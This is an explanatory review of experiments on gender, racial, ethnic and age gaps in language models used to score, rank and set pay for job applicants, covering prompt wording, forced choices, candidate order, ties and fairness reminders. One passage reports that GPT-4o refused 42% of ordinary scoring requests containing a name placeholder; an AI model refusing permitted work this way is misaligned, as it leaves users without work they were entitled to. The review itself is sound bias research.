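### Qualification, hiring and pay

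The researchers used 120 real résumés, five from each of 24 fields. In one version of the experiment, they added popular male or female first names. In the other, they used gender-neutral names such as Jordan, followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". The model acted as a hiring manager looking for the most qualified candidates and answered each question in a separate prompt:

- How qualified is this candidate, from 1 (completely unqualified) to 10 (overqualified)?
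- Do you hire this candidate, given that places are limited?
- What annual compensation do you offer, now that you have found someone you are excited to hire?

The first question is close to a plain screening instruction, although its scale is odd because a 10 means "overqualified", which is not clearly better than an 8. None of the three questions mentions fit or agency. Each question was asked in a separate prompt, so one answer could not influence another.

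Across all models, women were 14.5% more likely than men to be hired, so a model that hired 50 of 100 men would hire about 57 of 100 women. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all fields combined, and the largest in a single field was 11 cents, from Mistral in consulting. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) also found a preference for White women's names in hiring decisions by GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

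Gerszberg and colleagues call it a double standard that women are rated more qualified but offered less pay, but their significance tests suggest that the two gaps come largely from different models. In the experiment with pronouns, only Gemini and GPT-4 had a statistically significant gap between men and women on qualification. They were also the only two models that did not offer women less pay on average. The other five had a significant gap only on pay. With gendered names, only the smallest Llama model had significant gaps on both questions. Some of the other models may have had gaps too small to detect, but an employer shouldn't assume that a model that rates women higher will also offer them less.

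Several things could explain the reversal between hiring and pay. A salary offer is partly a prediction about the labour market, where women working full time in the US earned 84 cents for every dollar men earned in 2024. A model could reproduce some of that gap while judging the two candidates equal. Salaries also have no fixed maximum and can show a 2% difference that would usually be lost to rounding on a ten-point score. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models overcompensate when they detect a risk of bias, and a hiring decision probably looks more like a test of discrimination than a salary request does. Researchers could help separate the first explanation from the others by asking models what the market would pay in some prompts and what the employer should pay in others.

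The researchers also tried adding two instructions to the prompts. One asked for a reason with the answer, and the other told the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by being fair and unbiased. Neither reduced the gaps consistently. When asked for reasons, the models hired 15% fewer candidates with gendered names and 26% fewer with pronouns. In the experiment with Meta's culture text, by contrast, reasoning had made models more lenient.

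To compare the prompts, Gerszberg and colleagues defined bias as 1 − p, where p is the p-value for a difference between two groups, and averaged it over the pairs of groups. This score poorly measures the size of a gap. If a model has no gap, its p-values fall evenly between 0 and 1, so its bias score averages 0.5 instead of 0. A prompt that makes the answers noisier can also appear to reduce bias.

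Adding the sentence about company values strengthened the evidence of a gender gap in hiring for five of six models with gendered names and six of seven with pronouns. In GPT-3.5, the p-value for gendered names fell from 0.01 to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. Most of the models already favoured women in hiring, so the sentence probably increased women's advantage. Under one of the added instructions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man.

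### Salary estimates "based on the name only"

Keita and colleagues also found higher pay for men in an experiment that changed what the model was supposed to focus on. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in the name, honorific, pronouns, some descriptive phrases, and a clause about affiliations and languages.

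Five models estimated a salary for every version under each of the three instructions (name only, name and pronouns, or entire profile). The prompt always included the full résumé. The table shows how much men's average salary exceeded women's, as a percentage of the women's average. A dagger marks a gap that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Recruiter: name only | Recruiter: name and pronouns | Recruiter: entire profile | Senior expert: name only | Senior expert: name and pronouns | Senior expert: entire profile |
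|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek | 4.5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama | 1.3% | 0.4%† | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Mistral | 4.3% | 4.4% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

Under the entire-profile instruction, men had the advantage in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The gap was larger under the name-only instruction, often about twice as large, in all eight combinations that didn't involve Llama. Mentioning pronouns made little difference in models other than Llama, perhaps because the honorific in the name line already showed the candidate's gender.

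The apparent framing effect may occur because the name-only instruction creates the gap it is supposed to reveal. A name contains no information about skills or experience, so a model that follows the instruction can use only what it associates with the name, such as gender, ethnicity or class. Keita and colleagues call this a possible demand effect, meaning that the request encourages the response. They treat the instruction as a stress test, not as an example of normal use.

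The models evidently didn't follow the name-only instruction literally. If they had predicted typical earnings from gender alone, their predicted salaries for men could have been about 19% higher than for women, because men earn 100 dollars for every 84 women earn. The largest gap under this instruction was 4.5%, so the models probably still used the résumé.

It is also unclear whether the gap grew because the model gave more weight to the name or because it gave less weight to everything else. Researchers could test this by instructing the model to set a salary based only on the candidate's ID number, which would direct it away from the work history without pointing it to the name. If the gap still grew, the model would be relying on gender without being asked to.

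### Names and descriptions

The 0.98% to 2.82% advantage reflects more than the name, because the male-coded and female-coded descriptors also differed in their adjectives (such as "decisive" and "empathetic"), leadership phrases and sentences about colleagues. To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues combined each identity header (name, honorific and pronouns) with each set of descriptors for 300 of the résumés, in White and Black versions.

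In the next table, the header effect is the change in salary from a woman's header to a man's with the same descriptors. The descriptor effect is the change from female-coded to male-coded descriptors with the same header. Figures are percentages of the average salary for the original women's versions, and a dagger marks a result that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Recruiter: header | Recruiter: descriptors | Recruiter: both | Senior expert: header | Senior expert: descriptors | Senior expert: both |
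|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%† | +1.03% | +0.62% | −0.19%† | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% | +0.45%† | +1.51% | +1.96% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% | +0.47%† | +2.85% | +3.32% |

A man's header significantly raised the salary in four of the eight cases, where it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the combined gap, while the descriptors raised the salary in all eight. With GPT-4o-mini, all of the combined gap came from the descriptors, and the header effect slightly favoured women. GPT-4o-mini also favoured women in the callback experiment by Gao and colleagues, so the two results conflict less than the combined gap suggests.

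Some of the descriptor effect may be a reasonable response to the text. The men's versions could include phrases such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", which suggest better-paid experience. When both versions had the same leadership phrase in the main experiment, the gap remained positive in all ten combinations of model and role but was statistically significant in only six. The adjectives and the sentences about colleagues still differed in that comparison.

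Racial gaps varied more between models. Under the entire-profile instruction, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups of the same gender were significant for GPT-3.5 in the recruiter role, compared with none for Llama. Asian candidates tended to have the highest salaries, and White and Native American candidates the lowest. However, the cues may not have conveyed race equally well. When the researchers asked four models to identify the candidate's group, the models identified the White versions as intended only 8% of the time. In most of the other cases, they answered that they couldn't tell.

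### The recruiter's role

The two roles differed in more than time pressure and fairness training. The ordinary recruiter had 4 to 10 years of experience and often relied on intuition, while the senior expert had 10 to 25 years and used standardised frameworks. One might expect the senior expert's scores to show smaller demographic gaps.

The senior role had an inconsistent effect on the gap. Keita and colleagues compared the roles for five models under three instructions and found a significant change in nine of the fifteen cases. The senior role narrowed the gap in seven of those, by $250 to $1,004, and widened it in two, both with Llama. Under the entire-profile instruction, which is closest to normal use, only GPT-3.5's gap changed significantly, falling by $321.

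In the header experiment, the estimated effect of the man's header changed in different directions when the models acted as a senior expert instead of an ordinary recruiter. It fell in DeepSeek and Mistral, rose in Llama and moved slightly towards zero in GPT-4o-mini. The result seems more encouraging if only significant effects are counted, because the header had one in three of the four models as the recruiter and in only one as the expert.

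The role had a larger effect on everyone's pay. The senior expert role raised Llama's average estimate by 7.2% and lowered Mistral's by 9.4%. The runs also differed in other ways, and more than 40% of Mistral's salary answers in the senior expert role came from a separate run on a local computer. Some of the difference between roles may come from the technical setup. Even with identical runs, the experiment couldn't have shown whether experience, standardised methods or fairness training was responsible, because all three changed together.

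### Job titles and written recommendations

Keita and colleagues asked for two other judgments of the same candidates. In one task, the models suggested ten suitable job titles. The first title was managerial more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. Since the men's descriptors included more senior-sounding roles, the models could have been responding to the text as well as to gender.

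The men's and women's top-five lists differed a great deal. Even with GPT-4o-mini, the most consistent model, their average overlap was only 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. Most of that difference may be noise. In a small check on eight résumés, GPT-4o-mini's overlap was 0.52 when it answered the same prompt twice and 0.53 when the gender changed.

In the other task, the models wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences, and the researchers counted the warm and agentic adjectives. Warm adjectives made up a larger share of the total for women (by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points), and agentic adjectives made up a larger share for men (by 0.3 to 2.1 points). This matches the stereotypes in role congruity theory, but the résumés already contained such words. "Strong" made up about two thirds of the agentic adjectives, and the researchers had inserted it only into men's résumés.

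With the inserted words removed from both recommendations, the agency difference for the ordinary recruiter shrank to between 0.01 and 0.53 points. The warmth difference disappeared in Mistral and nearly disappeared in GPT-4o-mini, but 70% of it remained in DeepSeek. The header had only one significant effect on these adjectives, and it went against the stereotype. GPT-4o-mini, as the senior expert, used fewer agentic adjectives when the header was a man's and the descriptors stayed the same. So men's higher salary estimates don't imply that the models also described them as more agentic because of their names.

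### Rewording a request that includes fit

A more typical screening prompt asks for several ratings and then a decision. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used this format with applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district.

The researchers started with 801 real applicants who had submitted a résumé and recorded answers to interview questions. They made eight versions of each applicant, with names and pronouns signalling a woman or man who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. The model read the job description, the résumé and an interview transcript, then summarized the candidate's strengths and weaknesses. It rated professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5, then used these three factors to rate whether the school should hire the candidate.

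All eight models in the experiment rated women moderately higher than men on the hiring recommendation. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above White ones, with smaller differences in the two Mistral models. Gaebler and colleagues translate these differences into hiring-rate gaps of a few percentage points in the supplemental material for *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, which extends the audit to eleven models. The gaps were largest when only a rating of 5 counted as a pass.

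The researchers tested several changes to the prompt with GPT-3.5, whose gaps were about average:

- Four rewordings, produced by translating the prompt into another language and back, used different terms such as "suitability" instead of "fit" and "educator" instead of "teacher".
- One version removed the written summary.
- One removed the interview transcript, so that the model saw only the résumé.
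- One replaced the Texas district with a mostly White district in West Virginia.
- One added an instruction to follow federal guidance on employment discrimination.

None of these changes altered the general pattern. Under each version, GPT-3.5's average differences were no more than about 0.2 standard deviations and still favoured women and minority candidates. The four rewordings produced slightly more variation than estimation error would explain. For the other changes, Gaebler and colleagues found modest variation, often within the expected error.

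This is useful evidence that replacing "fit" with "suitability" makes little difference, at least with that model. It shows little about what would happen without a fit question, because the changes kept the basic task of rating fit, and the original hiring recommendation included that rating by design. A direct comparison would need to remove the professionalism and fit ratings and ask only whether the candidate's experience met the requirements.

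The limited effect of rewording may not hold for other models or languages. Burema, Schuth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two smaller models on hiring decisions in Dutch. They varied applicants' gender and country of origin, either stating them or using first names. All four models showed some social bias and were sensitive to how the prompts were written.

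The same four models were sensitive to wording in *Evaluating Dutch Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Burema, 2025), a master's thesis that used handwritten prompts and asked them to hire or reject candidates. This sensitivity isn't necessarily a framing effect, because a prompt can change how many people a model hires without changing the gap between groups.

### Gaps on separate criteria

The models in the audit of teaching applicants rated both fit and experience, so the audit could have shown whether the gaps were larger for fit. But Gaebler and colleagues' main analysis covered only the hiring recommendation. They requested the other ratings and the summary to encourage a better final answer.

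Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) compare criteria in *FAIRE*. They took real résumés from ten fields and changed details such as names or activities to signal different racial groups. Five models then scored each résumé against a job description on five criteria, including skill relevance and "cultural fit/personal traits". For each model and criterion, the table gives the largest difference between one racial group's average score and the original résumé's score. Overall scores averaged between 4.1 and 4.8.

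| Model | Cultural fit | Significance or impact | Skill relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.80 (Asian) | +0.60 (Asian) | +0.40 (Asian) |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.10 (Hispanic) | −0.04 (Asian) | −0.05 (Native American) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.20 (Hispanic) | +0.14 (Black) | +0.10 (White) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.20 (Asian) | −0.18 (Asian) | −0.10 (Black) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.50 (Asian) | −0.40 (Asian) | −0.30 (Black) |

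As the vagueness explanation predicts, the difference was larger for cultural fit than for skill relevance in all five models, and twice as large in four of them.

But these differences compare each group's scores with the original résumé's, so they don't measure gaps between racial groups. Llama's overall scores fell by 0.26 to 0.36 points for every group, including White candidates, so most of the drop came from editing the résumé, regardless of group. The highest and lowest groups were only 0.10 points apart. If cultural fit scores are more sensitive to any edit, they could show larger differences in the table without a larger racial gap.

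Noise also inflates the largest of five differences, as it does the within-candidate range, especially for a criterion with less repeatable scores. Wen and colleagues give no margins of error for the comparison of criteria, so it's hard to tell whether GPT-4o-mini's 0.10 and 0.05 differ by more than chance. Changes to activities create another problem, because a model could reasonably consider a volunteer role relevant to personal traits but not to technical skills.

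Nghiem and colleagues also found smaller group differences for competence than for agency or fit, though all the differences were tiny. Together, the two experiments give some support to the idea that gaps are larger on subjective criteria than on factual ones, but they don't show that adding a question about fit would increase the gap in a hiring decision.

The direction depends more clearly on the model. In the table, the cultural fit criterion raised GPT-4o's scores for Asian candidates and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and Llama's. The affected group can change with the criterion even within a single model, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The salary results also make it hard to treat subjective judgments as a single category. A pay offer involves as much judgment as a hiring decision, yet in the experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues, men had the advantage in pay offers and women in hiring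 decisions. Newer models may not repeat that split, since GPT 5.4 favoured women on pay in part of the *Automating inequality?* experiment.

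## Scores, rankings, written reasons and fairness reminders

An employer who starts asking about fit often changes other parts of the prompt too. "Score this résumé from 1 to 10" may become "Which of these two people would fit the team better?", perhaps with a request for reasons and a reminder to be fair. If the gap between groups then grows, the word "fit" may not be the cause. In experiments on these other changes, asking for a choice between candidates usually affected gaps more than rewording the request did.

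### Separate scores and rankings

*Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, a Texas A&M University poster by Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues, tested four models on identical résumés under names signalling White and Black women and men. When the models scored each résumé separately, the groups' averages differed by less than 1 point out of 100. When the models ranked the candidates, they put White women first in 40% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance, and Black men last in 34.7%. On average, Black candidates placed 0.28 positions lower than White candidates, and men 0.32 positions lower than women.

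The order of the groups stayed the same under eight prompt styles. A "blind evaluation" style produced the smallest differences but didn't remove them. So rewording the ranking prompt mattered less than asking for a ranking at all. However, the models differed in a way the pooled results don't show, with GPT favouring Black men's names over White women's.

A larger experiment on gender found a similar contrast between choosing and rating candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, 22 models chose between two different CVs from the same profession, for 700 job descriptions. Each pair appeared twice, with the man's and woman's names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, and all 22 favoured women. When they rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no model had a statistically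 significant gap.

### How a forced choice enlarges a small difference

Suppose a grader's underlying impression of a résumé is 0.1 points higher, on a ten-point scale, with one name than with another. Whole-number scores will usually hide this, and both copies will get a 7. If the grader has to choose one copy, it can't express how close they were. Suppose also that its impression of each copy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that the favoured name wins is then

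P = Φ(0.1 / (√2 × 0.1)) = Φ(0.71) = 76%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The other name wins 24% of the time, less than a third as often, because of a difference too small to show up in most scores.

The two copies are identical except for the name, so only the name and the noise separate their scores. Real applicants also differ in quality, among other things. If their quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same preference gives the favoured name only a 53% chance of beating a randomly chosen competitor. A test that pairs identical résumés therefore models a choice between two very similar finalists well, but it exaggerates the effect on a mixed pool of applicants.

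This arithmetic accounts for only part of the gender gap in Rozado's experiment. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped and the models had always chosen the CV they rated higher, women's rating advantage of 0.09 standard deviations would have led the models to choose the woman in at most about 54% of pairs. Seeing a man's and a woman's name side by side may make gender more influential, although coarse ratings could also have hidden part of the preference. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised women's share of the choices further, to 58.9%.

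### The candidate listed first

The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models chose the first CV in 63.5% of cases, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favoured it. Women and men came first equally often, so the two averages (63.5% for the first CV and 56.9% for women) determine the rates for each order:

| Order | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman listed first | 70.4% | 29.6% |
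| Man listed first | 43.4% | 56.6% |

Being listed first instead of second raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points. Having a woman's name instead of a man's raised it by about 14 points for a candidate in the same position. A woman listed second was usually not chosen, despite the overall preference for women.

If one racial group's surnames tend to come earlier in the alphabet, an employer who compares candidates in alphabetical order could therefore create a racial gap without the model responding to race. Running each comparison in both orders prevents this, but it also makes the model's response to names look smaller, because whenever position alone decides the outcome, each candidate wins once and the pair counts as equal treatment.

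Labels can have a similar effect. When Rozado replaced men's names with "Candidate A" and women's with "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. An auditor could have mistaken this for a slight preference for men, even though the labels hid each candidate's gender. The difference between men and women disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels between them.

### Allowing a tie

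*Beyond the Name* had nine open-weight models compare résumés with and without a section hinting at the candidate's ethnic background. One version of the prompt forbade ties, another allowed them and a third encouraged them. When ties were an option, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs. When ties were forbidden, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. In forced comparisons with Anglo candidates, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold, but this apparent disparity disappeared once the models could declare a tie.

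*Beyond the Name* attributes the 0.39 ratio to the test format, because the models' separate suitability scores barely differed between groups. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that the models judged minority candidates much less suitable. But an employer who made the models face the same forced choices would still select the groups unequally.

Research on LLM judges outside hiring has found similar results. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that comparing two answers directly strengthened models' preferences for long or authoritative-sounding text. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that models rejected ties between equally good answers but often gave those answers identical scores when grading them separately.

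Repeating a close comparison can also change the winner. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers 50 times each. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points with one model and 0.36 with the other, yet the models often picked a winner. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, which may explain some of these differences.

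Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) paired equally qualified résumés that carried different demographic signals in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. The models could decline to choose between the two but didn't do so reliably. They selected the groups at different rates, sometimes favouring Black candidates and women. Three versions of the prompts gave similar results.

The results probably differ partly because the résumés were more alike in one study than in the other. Castleman and colleagues reworded each copy, so the models could prefer one copy's style, whereas the résumés in *Beyond the Name* were identical outside one section. Real applicants' résumés differ far more, so an employer shouldn't count on a tie option to remove a gap. Ties can also be mistakes, and Castleman and colleagues count a refusal to choose as an error when one candidate is clearly stronger.

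### An age gap in both formats

Separate ratings don't remove every gap. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models chose which of two applicants to interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile and ran each version ten times in each position.

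After post-training, most of the models favoured younger applicants more strongly. Compared with applicants under 35, the disadvantage of those over 45 grew by an average of 3.6 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with single ratings from 1 to 10, post-training lowered older applicants' relative ratings by 0.075 points.

The two shifts are in different units, so the smaller figure for ratings doesn't necessarily mean a smaller effect. If the models' underlying assessments of applicants follow a bell curve, a 3.6-point shift in a two-way choice corresponds to a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between the applicants. A shift of 0.075 rating points would be just as large if ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.6. The underlying preference may therefore be about the same size in both formats.

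The wording changed along with the format, because the models were asked who should be interviewed in the comparison and how suitable the applicant was in the rating. The models may also have been responding to more than age, because an early graduation date beside an unchanged job title can suggest a slower career.

### Cultural markers and the scoring instruction

*Small Changes, Big Impact* tests both formats on résumés without names. The researchers wrote one résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. This produced 4,100 résumés, including the originals. Eighteen models scored every résumé from 1 to 100. They also compared each altered version with its original, seeing the pair in both orders and with the option to declare a tie.

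The researchers measured disparity as the best group's result minus the worst group's. For comparisons, a group's result was its share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. For scores, it was how often the group's résumés reached the highest score for the job. Average disparity was almost the same for comparisons (0.065) and scores (0.063). Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally did best, and Malay and Indian candidates worst.

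This result may be compatible with the near-zero gaps that Bamgbelu and colleagues found in separate scoring, because the experiment counts only the highest scores as successes. If one résumé gets 86 and the other 40 get 85, only the first counts. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing the top résumés, and the groups' average scores could have been much closer than the disparity suggests.

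The original scoring prompt told models to use the full range of scores and be precise, which might have encouraged them to make distinctions where none existed. The researchers repeated the scoring on four smaller models with two other versions of the prompt.

| Scoring instruction | Average disparity |
|---|---|
| Use the full range and be precise | 0.067 |
| No instruction about the range | 0.064 |
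| Identical candidates should receive identical scores | 0.061 |

A Chinese or Caucasian group came first in all eight runs with the new versions. The instruction about the range evidently didn't create the disparity. The average disparity changed only slightly, but in Qwen3-8B the instruction about identical scores raised the disparity from 0.036 to 0.068.

That instruction was unlikely to help much. The models graded one résumé at a time, so they couldn't check whether they had given similar candidates the same score. The candidates also differed in their languages and interests.

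### Written reasons

In the same experiment, the researchers tested prompts that asked for two or three sentences of reasoning before the answer. Average disparity rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in scoring. *Small Changes, Big Impact* suggests that asking for explanations may amplify bias, but the evidence for a general effect is weak because disparity fell in nine of the 18 models in comparisons and eight in scoring, which is close to what chance would produce.

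Reasons may still matter in some models, as they did for Gemini in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, so an employer would have to test the model it uses.

A model writes its response from beginning to end, so written reasons can influence a score only if they come before it. Hoffstedde and colleagues asked for four scores and then an explanation, so the explanation may be useful as a record, but it couldn't have changed the scores.

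### Ignoring a name and removing it

Hoffstedde and colleagues compared a fairness reminder with name removal. They used 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with 12 women's and 12 men's names, and had five models score each version separately. In the reminder, they told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name.

Women's average advantage was 0.162 points on the ten-point scale without the reminder and 0.137 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women still had a significant advantage in all five models. The confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to 0.068 points, about two fifths of the original gap, so the reminder might have had a modest benefit. The standardised gap fell in GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini but rose in Llama. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one reminder, and another wording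 might work better.

They then used software to replace each name with a placeholder. In the four models they could analyse, this removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point advantage. The result was almost guaranteed, because the man's and woman's versions were the same text without the name, so any remaining difference could only be noise. These identical prompts received different scores about 17% of the time, even at a temperature of zero.

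GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests containing the placeholder, which labelled the missing name as a private person's. Hoffstedde and colleagues attributed the refusals to the model's safety filter and left GPT-4o out of the analysis. A plainer substitute, such as "the applicant", might avoid the refusals, but they didn't test one.

A fairness reminder is less dependable than removing the name because it leaves the name in the prompt and relies on the model to follow an instruction. The model calculates its score from the whole text, so the name can affect how it interprets an ambiguous line about leadership. The model can't subtract this effect because it has no record of the score it would have given without the name. The reminder may also draw attention to gender, as the sentence about company values may have done in the experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues.

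### Why anonymised résumés still reveal background

An application can still reveal ethnicity or gender after the name is removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Gemini 3 Flash identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly from the added details, and the list of languages alone was enough. Gender was harder to identify from languages, but activities, volunteering and hobbies together revealed it.

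Even if an employer also removed the languages, a model might still infer a candidate's ethnic background. In *Beyond the Name*, every résumé listed only English, but the models still identified the intended background in about 76% of cases from descriptions of community work, activities and interests. They were always right when the clues were explicit. With the subtlest clues, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

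A model that can identify a candidate's background won't necessarily score the candidate differently, as the nearly equal suitability scores in *Beyond the Name* show. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, however, adding only a line about languages to the résumés changed the outcome of comparisons. Résumés with Chinese-associated languages won most often in all four models tested, and the difference between the best and worst groups' win rates ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points.

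Some of that preference could be reasonable, because Mandarin could be useful in many Singapore workplaces even though none of the job advertisements required a particular language. A languages line can be both a qualification and a clue to ethnicity, so deleting it may reduce a gap while hiding a relevant skill. Volunteering and club leadership raise the same problem.

### Separating format from a question about fit

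Forcing a choice, reordering candidates and removing names had larger effects than most rewordings in these experiments. An exception was a small change to the wording of the rule about ties, which had a very large effect because it changed which answers the model could give.

The studies disagree about how well separate scoring protects against gaps. Bamgbelu and colleagues found almost no gaps, while the models in the Japanese experiment scored every candidate separately and still favoured women. The models, names and résumés all differed between the studies, so we can't assume that separate scoring alone makes a grader fair.

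In the Japanese experiment, women's advantage was smaller for fit with Japanese workplace culture (0.141 points) than for the overall evaluation (0.162 points). This is only a limited test of fit wording because both scores came from the same response, so neither can replace a score from a plain prompt.

To separate the two influences, a researcher could give the same pairs of résumés to a model under four prompts:

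| | Match with the job description | Fit with the team |
|---|---|---|
| Score each résumé separately | prompt 1 | prompt 2 |
| Choose one of the two | prompt 3 | prompt 4 |

For prompts 1 and 2, the researcher would count the higher-scoring résumé as the winner and a tie as half a win for each candidate. All four gaps would then be differences in win rates. Comparing prompts 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, would show the effect of asking about fit. An employer replacing an old system might compare prompts 1 and 4, but that would mix the effect of asking about fit with the effect of forcing a choice.

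## Evidence from real applicants and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far changed a few cues on a résumé, but Keita and colleagues point out that identity cues occur together on real résumés. Data on real applicants can show who gets through a screen in practice, but can't separate a response to race or gender from differences in applicants' qualifications, writing style and choice of jobs.

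Comparing different applicants is also less precise than changing the name on the same application. Suppose 400 White and 100 Black people apply for a job, and about half of each group passes. The difference in pass rates has a margin of error of 11 percentage points. If a researcher instead submits each of 800 applications under both a White and a Black name, and the decision changes for 10% of them, the margin is about 2 points. In the audit of teaching applicants by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, the impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise for strong conclusions, so the researchers added name-swap tests, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*.

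Measuring a framing effect is even harder, because employers normally score each applicant with one prompt. If an employer adds a question about fit to its prompt in March, any change in the demographic score gap between February and April could come from the question or from differences between the two months' applicants.

### GPT-4 and human raters on 736 résumés

Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, ran several prompts on the same real applicants but didn't compare group differences between the prompts. They used 736 unaltered résumés from applicants for jobs as project managers, accountants, salespeople or engineers. GPT-4 Turbo scored each résumé from 1 to 5 on work experience, skills, education and certifications. Four trained students also rated each résumé, and the researchers averaged the students' scores.

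GPT-4 and the students often disagreed. Their scores correlated at 0.57 for work experience and 0.34 to 0.41 for the other criteria. Some of the disagreement came from different scoring rules. If a job required no certifications and the candidate had none, the students gave a 3, for meeting the requirements, while GPT-4 gave a 1. The original prompt told GPT-4 to be strict but didn't define the five scores.

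The researchers then tried three more detailed prompts on 198 résumés. The first defined the task and the scoring criteria, the second divided the work into steps, and the third added an example of a human rating. The table shows how many of GPT-4's scores exactly matched the human rating.

| Criterion | Original prompt | Scoring criteria | Steps | Steps and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 65 | 70 | 60 | 68 |
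| Skills | 42 | 47 | 45 | 57 |
| Education | 62 | 102 | 110 | 88 |
| Certifications | 34 | 108 | 119 | 122 |

The table probably overstates the improvement. The researchers chose résumés on which GPT-4 and the students had differed by at least two points, and GPT-4 had scored each résumé only once. Some of those scores may have been unusual by chance, in which case rerunning the original prompt would also have improved agreement.

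Defining the scores resembles Quinn's comparison of a grade-level scale with a rubric. The researchers knew the applicants' race and gender, so they could have checked whether the clearer prompts narrowed the group differences, but they reported those differences only for the original prompt. The next table gives these differences in standard deviations, with GPT-4's figure first and the students' second.

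| Groups compared | Work experience | Skills | Education | Certifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and White | 0.33 / 0.77 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.13 / 0.56 |
| African American and White | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.08 / 0.37 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.28 |
| Multiracial and White | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.41 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
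| Men and women | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 0.03 |

All the figures are positive, and Vaishampayan and colleagues don't say which group scored higher. They conclude that GPT-4 did not show larger group differences than the human raters, but its difference was larger in 11 of the 20 comparisons. The confidence intervals for GPT-4 and the students didn't overlap in three comparisons. The students' difference was larger in two of these (Asian and White applicants on work experience and on certifications), and GPT-4's was larger in the third (men and women on certifications).

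The groups had also applied for different jobs. Of the 115 Asian applicants, 64 applied for engineering posts, compared with 46 of the 336 White applicants. Women made up 139 of the 196 applicants for accounting jobs but 30 of the 196 for project management. These differences in jobs, rather than how GPT-4 treats women, might explain its gender difference on certifications. If jobs that required no certifications attracted mostly one gender, marking applicants down for having none would create a gender difference in GPT-4's scores but not in the students'. Comparing men and women within each job title would test this.

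Vaishampayan and colleagues suggest that names have less influence on answers about concrete criteria than on answers to a broad question, such as whether to hire someone. This agrees with the vagueness explanation, but they didn't ask the broad question, so their data can't test it.

### A vendor's comparison on declared race and gender

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared nine LLMs with Match Score, a hiring model sold by their employer, Eightfold, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, whose candidates had declared their race, gender or both. Software removed names and other personal details from the résumés before any model processed them.

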